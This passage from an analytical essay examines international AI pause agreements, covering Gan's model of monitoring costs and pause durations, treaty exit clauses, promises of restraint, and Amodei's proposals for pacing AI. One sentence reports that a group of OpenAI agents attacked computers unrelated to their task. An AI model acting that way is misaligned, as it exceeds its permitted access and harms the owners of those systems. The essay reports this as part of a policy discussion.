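The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the pause is worth, so both countries would rather race. Even before then, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

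Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

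Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. Halving the cost lowers it to 3.45 months. In that case, the limit of 31.8 months arises only because the pause is due to end at month 36, too soon for a later cheat to catch up. In Gan's illustration, matched safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent while both sides pause. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

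### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose these inputs rather than measuring them. He writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control. He took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. When he replaced the chances of catastrophe with ones from his own simulation of AI development, a pause could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a milder version of that simulation, it could hold only until month 0.1. The example also starts from less capable AI than Plan A's five-year pause would, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long Plan A would last.

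The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it holds whenever compute keeps growing while capability stands still. A treaty that limited the production of new chips as well as their use would make the window shrink more slowly, though it would also make computing more expensive for customers. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that compute accumulated during a pause, which it calls "dry tinder", could make AI advance faster and more dangerously once the pause ends.

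Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, cheating would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a would-be cheat complies only because it can expect to gain no more by cheating. A cautious government might want to reduce that chance of success to 10 per cent. On Gan's figures, the monitoring needed would impose a burden of 5.2 points on that government at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains by not racing.

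Another questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as a rival overtakes it. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still finishes first. A temporary lead would have to be useful in itself, for instance in a cyberattack, to justify the payoff of 3.2.

Gan's most important omission is the danger, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspectors learn things that would help in a conflict. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. An inspected data centre might be running military work, and a list of every data centre could be used to choose targets for sabotage. If each country loses 0.5 points from this exposure, it would spend at most 1.0 on monitoring, the critical window would rise to 10.3 months, and the pause would stop being worthwhile before month six. Techniques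 that let auditors check records without reading the underlying data are therefore as valuable as cheaper inspectors.

### How a pause would end

Before they enter a pause, governments will want to know how they can get out of it. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

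The limits could be lifted once AI is safe enough, but someone would have to judge when that is. A council of experts could decide, though governments might weigh unemployment against the loss of control over AI differently. A list of technical problems to solve would be clearer, but companies would have a strong financial reason to satisfy its wording without making AI safe. A fixed expiry date would be easiest to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the pause preparing to race.

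Finke recommends that the limits last for a fixed period and that states set up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. This postpones the hardest decision until people know more, but governments would have to sign without knowing what that decision will be.

A state could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement getting enough chips for a frontier training run. Members would need to resume their own work before that country finished building its data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke proposes four months' notice. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

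The withdrawal clause lets a state that fears an outsider leave quickly, but this may give the remaining members too little time to prepare for that state's own return to the race. Open withdrawal is still less dangerous than secret cheating, because the others can begin to respond on the day they receive notice. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Withdrawal can also be messy. Other states still dispute whether North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid.

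### Showing restraint alone

A country might also try to reassure its rivals without an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other countries believed it was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, since a rival that feared for its survival might attack first. They define restraint as a credible commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. The United States could make this commitment without slowing its training of AI models.

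Some of the proposed measures would attach serious consequences to breaking a promise. For example, an American president could publicly commit to respecting other countries' sovereignty, and developers could write the same principle into the rules that govern their models. Measures that would remove the option of attacking are more convincing, but they mostly depend on technology that does not exist yet, such as systems that automatically become less capable after a set time.

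Promises of restraint have two weaknesses. First, the loss of reputation that would deter a government from breaking its promise today might seem trivial to one that could dominate the world, so an aggressive state could act with restraint until it gained that power. Second, a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election. Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain the power to dominate the world.

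Real rivals are unlikely to be so certain, and a promise of restraint that they only partly believe may be enough to reassure them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Multiplying these gives a 20 per cent danger. If the American promise cut the last figure to 40 per cent, the danger would fall to 10 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

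The leading country could also pause alone. In Gan's simulation, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone for a year and 27 per cent if both pause for a year. Pausing alone works almost as well because the leader's lead lasts just long enough. But this result depends on assuming that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes developing advanced AI safely. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent even if both countries pause for two years.

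Anthropic has tried something similar on a small scale. In November 2026 it said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei, its chief executive, calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival government could learn from the delay that an American company will accept some commercial cost for safety, but it would learn much less about what the American government will do.

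### The fear of handing over the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and he wants democratic countries to coordinate limits and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not want to give up the American lead, and he writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

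His main condition is that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which he and others put at between six months and a year. If they slowed further, he argues, China could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

Amodei therefore argues that any agreement with Beijing must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a breach would not give the violator an overwhelming military advantage. He would start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, then add safety tests before release, and perhaps later a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a broad limit on progress would be much harder, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. He was blunter by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part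 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's order of priorities is sensible, since the first steps would do little harm if the other side cheated. The speed limit is more doubtful. He compares it to SALT, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile launchers, whereas nobody has built a tool to measure how fast AI improves itself. In his November essay, he partly answers this objection by now calling for a law to keep each new frontier model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. Evaluators inside a company could check a waiting period far more easily than a speed limit, though China would have to let foreign evaluators into its laboratories or trust its own to report honestly.

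Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Gan's model supports this only in part. Halving the follower's diffusion, for example through better security at American companies, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, which gives the leader more time to respond. But a weaker follower may have less to gain from a deal. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of strategic control from a race instead of 50, the follower would be more tempted to cheat, and the pause could hold only until month 10.8.

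Bauschard adds that a growing American lead might convince Beijing to act before it lost the chance, perhaps against Taiwan. He also questions what a lead in AI would consist of, since an advantage in cyberattack is different from one in manufacturing, and a better model cannot produce drones without minerals, factories and engineers. If a lead in AI matters less than Amodei believes, a country that cheated on a pause would gain less, and a pause would be safer.

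President Trump has taken the opposite view, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". That belief makes restraint harder whether or not it is true. In Gan's example, if strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4, the critical window rises to 8.9 months, and the pause can hold only until about month 11.

### Who gains and what everyone loses

To Beijing, a pause can look like an attempt to freeze the race while the United States is ahead. The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to preserve American dominance (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). China Daily compared his proposed coordination to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Both newspapers speak for a government that wants more chips.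 But their complaint has substance, because Anthropic asks for a slowdown while also arguing, in *2028 AI leadership*, that democracies must keep their lead.

According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Plan A tries to meet this objection by letting other companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. That would make a pause fairer but more fragile. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could overtake a paused leader in 4.4 months, so no agreement could hold unless monitoring became much cheaper. To persuade China to sign, the United States would have to give up part of the lead that protects it against cheating.

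A similar worry applies to companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour firms that can afford large legal teams, and complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators. Public research and outside audits would make it harder for a few firms to shape the rules in their own favour, but the regulator of a worldwide pause would still have unusual power over a major industry.

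The lost benefits are harder to estimate. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a five-year pause, though people could keep using existing models. Plan A would give up much less than a pause that began today, because it would pause only after models had matched the best human experts, and researchers could use those models on medicine during the pause.

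Gan's payoffs largely don't account for this objection, because they assign a lower cost to pausing than to developing AI. If lost benefits raised the cost of pausing from 0.2 to 0.7, the pause would be worth 2.0 instead of 2.5, and the critical window would be about 21 months. Because the follower needs only 12 months to catch up, no agreement could then hold, even on the first day.
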